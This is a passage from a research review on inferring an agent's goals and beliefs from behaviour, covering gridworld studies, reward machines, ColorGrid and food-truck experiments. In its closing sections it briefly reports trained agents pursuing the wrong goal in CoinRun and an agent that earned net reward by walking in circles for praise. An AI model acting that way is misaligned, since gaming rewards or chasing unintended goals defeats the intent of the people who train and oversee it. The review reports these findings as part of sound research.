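Outside a game, the observer may not be able to list the agent's possible actions either. In a workplace example, Gelpí and colleagues had a language model generate likely actions as well as hypotheses, then scored how similar the real action was to each generated one. This gives a probability even to an action the model did not generate, though similar actions can serve different goals. A robot working with a person can also ask clarifying questions, and the method in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions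 and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) does so when the expected gain in information is worth the interruption.

### Goals that people made up

People also invent goals that are more complicated than a word or a square. For *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected 394 such goals in a game where the player launches a ball at a chosen power and angle. Participants described each goal, wrote its scoring rules and recorded at least six attempts at it. One goal gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each box broken on the way.

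The researchers translated the goals into short programs. A program can check whether something is true when the ball stops, whether it happened at any time, or whether several things happened in order, and then adds up the points. Reaching a coloured square would be one of the simplest goals such a program could express.

A computer inferred a participant's goal by simulating all 36,000 combinations of power and angle and scoring each one under every candidate goal, with partial credit for near misses. It then picked the goal that made the participant's shots most likely. It did better than chance in every test, choosing among two to eight candidates that were all invented for the same layout.

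The computer still chose from a supplied list of candidate goals, and Davidson and colleagues leave inventing the candidates to future work. They also asked participants for goals that were achievable and could be scored objectively, which excludes a goal such as making the ball's flight look graceful. Each attempt was a single launch, so the observer had no sequence of choices to interpret.

### Tasks with an order or a memory

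Suppose an agent in the example grid must take coffee from the top-left corner to an office in the top-right. It goes up the middle column, turns left for the coffee, then crosses back along the top row to the office. In the cell next to the coffee, it moves left on the way there and right on the way back. An observer who assumes that rewards depend only on the cell will find these moves contradictory. The office also has no single reward, because the agent is rewarded there only if it has coffee.

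A *reward machine* represents such a task by adding a small memory to the reward function. It has a few states, and what the agent encounters determines both the next state and the reward. If stepping on a decoration ends the task, the coffee machine looks like this:

| Memory | Agent reaches coffee | Agent reaches office | Agent steps on a decoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Now has coffee, reward 0 | No change, reward 0 | Task over, reward 0 |
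| Has coffee | No change, reward 0 | Task over, reward 1 | Task over, reward 0 |
| Task over | No change, reward 0 | No change, reward 0 | No change, reward 0 |

If the observer treats each combination of cell and memory as a separate state, the usual methods work again. The 25 cells and three memories give 75 states.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, used this idea to infer reward machines from behaviour alone. For each candidate machine, their program computes how probable the observed moves would be under the $\beta$ formula. It searches by making random changes, much as PolicyWalk does, but becomes less likely to accept a worse machine as the search goes on. It returns the best machine it finds, because averaging two machines has no clear meaning.

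They tested the program on three gridworlds with a demonstrator that sometimes made mistakes:

| Task | What the program inferred | Demonstrator's average reward | Average reward using the inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, after drying off if wet | Recharging pays and lava doesn't, but missed that recharging while wet earns nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | The exact machine | 0.55 | 0.68 |
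| Deliver strong coffee (2 points) or weak (1 point) | Both rewards, with one wrong change of memory | 1.37 | 2.0 |

In the third task, the program inferred that an agent carrying strong coffee would have weak coffee after stepping on a decoration, when the task would actually end. The inferred machines did at least as well as the demonstrator because the errors concerned events that an optimal agent avoids. The demonstrator rarely recharged while wet, and the best route had no water. If someone flooded that route, an agent using the inferred machine would have no reason to dry off before recharging.

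The researchers helped the program by telling it how many memory states the machine had, which rewards were possible and which cells contained coffee, water and so on. They also gave it between 100 and 1,000 episodes per task. Since no human observers took part, the study doesn't show whether people could infer such a task from a few walks.

### A changing goal and a helper

In the alien experiments, people adjusted their guesses when an alien seemed to change its goal. A helper has to do this while also acting on its guess. *ColorGrid* (2025) tests whether software can learn to do both. Two agents move around a 32-by-32 grid containing blocks of three colours. Taking a block of the goal colour earns the pair 1 point, and taking any other block loses them 1. The goal colour changes about once every 48 steps. One agent, the leader, always knows the current goal colour, but the follower has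 to infer it from what the leader does.

The researchers trained followers with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent learns separately from its own rewards. With the rewards above, taking a random block lost the follower a third of a point on average, and it learned to avoid every block. When the goal colour was worth 4 points, a random block gained points on average, and the follower took blocks of every colour. The follower learned to favour the goal colour only when a random block was worth zero points on average, and even then it made mistakes.

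A simple program that headed for the colour the leader had last taken did much better than all of these followers. Its rule is close to the latest-move rule from the alien experiments. It works because the leader seeks only the goal colour, so one block usually reveals the goal until the goal next changes.

The inference was therefore easy, but learning to make it from reward was hard. Changing how often the goal switched made little difference, even when it never switched. IPPO could also fail when both agents knew the goal colour. With a constant penalty for wrong blocks, the pair ended with a total of about −1. Phasing in the penalty raised this to 48.8 when the agents also trained to predict the goal colour.

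These results provide little evidence about human helpers, because the leader was also a program. The comparison of reward levels used a single random seed for each trained follower, so the exact scores could change if someone repeated it.

### When the agent cannot see everything

An agent that can't see the whole map may walk towards something that isn't there. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people a student looking for lunch on a small campus. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from the start. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

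People inferred that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck is not on the map, so an observer who considered only the visible trucks could not have identified his apparent favourite. The detour would have been pointless if he had known where every truck was.

The researchers' model infers beliefs and desires together. For a single action, it computes

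$$P(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\,P(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,P(P \mid S)\,P(B_0, D, S)$$

where $S$ is the situation, $P$ inside the brackets is what the agent sees, $D$ is its desires and $A$ is its action. $B$ covers the agent's beliefs before and after looking, $B_0$ and $B_1$. From right to left, the factors are the prior, what the agent would see, how that would change its beliefs, and how it would then act.

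In the first experiment, 16 people rated the agent's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people knew the agent's food preferences and had to work out from his path where the food carts were. He liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and either the Afghani or the Burmese cart might be closed. In one case he looked at the north spot, checked the west and went back north without checking the east. People inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart was in the west but closed. He would have stayed in the west if the Afghani cart had been open, and gone on to look in the east if it hadn't been there.

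The correlations with people's average answers were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true map | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model was the only one that did well on all three. But a rule based on movement predicted beliefs about as well after the researchers fitted its weights to people's answers. The correlation of 0.91 for desires is also weaker evidence than 73 scenarios suggest, because the scenarios fell into only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or turning back from the far one. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had almost no relationship with people's answers, though it did predict some of the variation for beliefs.

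### The argument over grids

Grids let researchers change one thing at a time. Baker and colleagues built their first set of scenarios by combining different trucks, walls, starting points and paths, then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Grids also let researchers check results against an exact answer. Topper and colleagues could find the single wrong change of memory in the two-coffee task because they knew the true machine. They would have missed it if they had looked only at the agent's perfect score. Such work is also easy to repeat, since the food-truck data and code are public and the second experiment ran online.

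A program's failure in a grid is often more informative than its success. *ColorGrid* involves no image recognition or motor control, so a method that cannot learn to help there is unlikely to do better in a kitchen. This argument is weaker for people who fail to infer a goal in a grid, because in a kitchen they can also use evidence such as where someone is looking and what that person says.

Results from coloured grids may not hold for richer tasks because the experimenter has already done much of the observer's work. Someone watching a person clear a table has to decide which details matter and think of possible goals, such as cleaning up, making room or looking for keys. In a grid, the colours show what matters and the instructions usually list the goals. Even in the open-ended block task, people were told that the goal was a word. A method can succeed in all of these settings without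 being able to identify what kind of goal an agent might have.

Researchers have also begun to relax the assumption that the observer knows which cells are alike, at least when the observer is a program. The program in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) isn't given this information. It uses the fact that if an agent behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, its memory of the task must differ too. The program then searches for labels and a reward machine that fit every such difference.

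In 4-by-4 grids, the method recovered the labels and the machine's changes of memory for a delivery task and a patrol of four rooms, apart from the names, which can't be inferred from behaviour. But it needed the agent's exact action probabilities after every history up to a set length. For the patrol, this produced about 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different memories. Choosing histories selectively reduced the number to about 292,000, which is still far more than a person could learn from watching a few episodes.

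### Which findings extend beyond grids

Several findings have some support outside gridworlds. People also use inverse planning in the block tasks, which involve no movement through a maze. Their answers to the MMToM-QA questions showed that they can allow for false beliefs in a household setting. Ziebart and colleagues' reward model predicted routes that matched real taxi routes for most of their distance. Trained agents have pursued the wrong goal in CoinRun and in a three-dimensional world, as well as in mazes. Observers attributed a concern for safety to a robot arm, as they did to agents on a grid.

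Other findings come only from grid studies. They include people's low accuracy in predicting a Q-learning agent's destination, the 70% who correctly judged the walker that had overlooked the notches, and the praise that gave an agent a net reward for walking in circles. The exact percentages probably won't hold even on other grids, since accuracy in predicting the Q-learning agent varied with the layout.

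How people make predictions can also change with the setting. Participants in Lage and colleagues' study described copying the agent's moves much more often in the HIV task than on the grid, so even if people infer goals on a grid, they may not do so in an unfamiliar domain.
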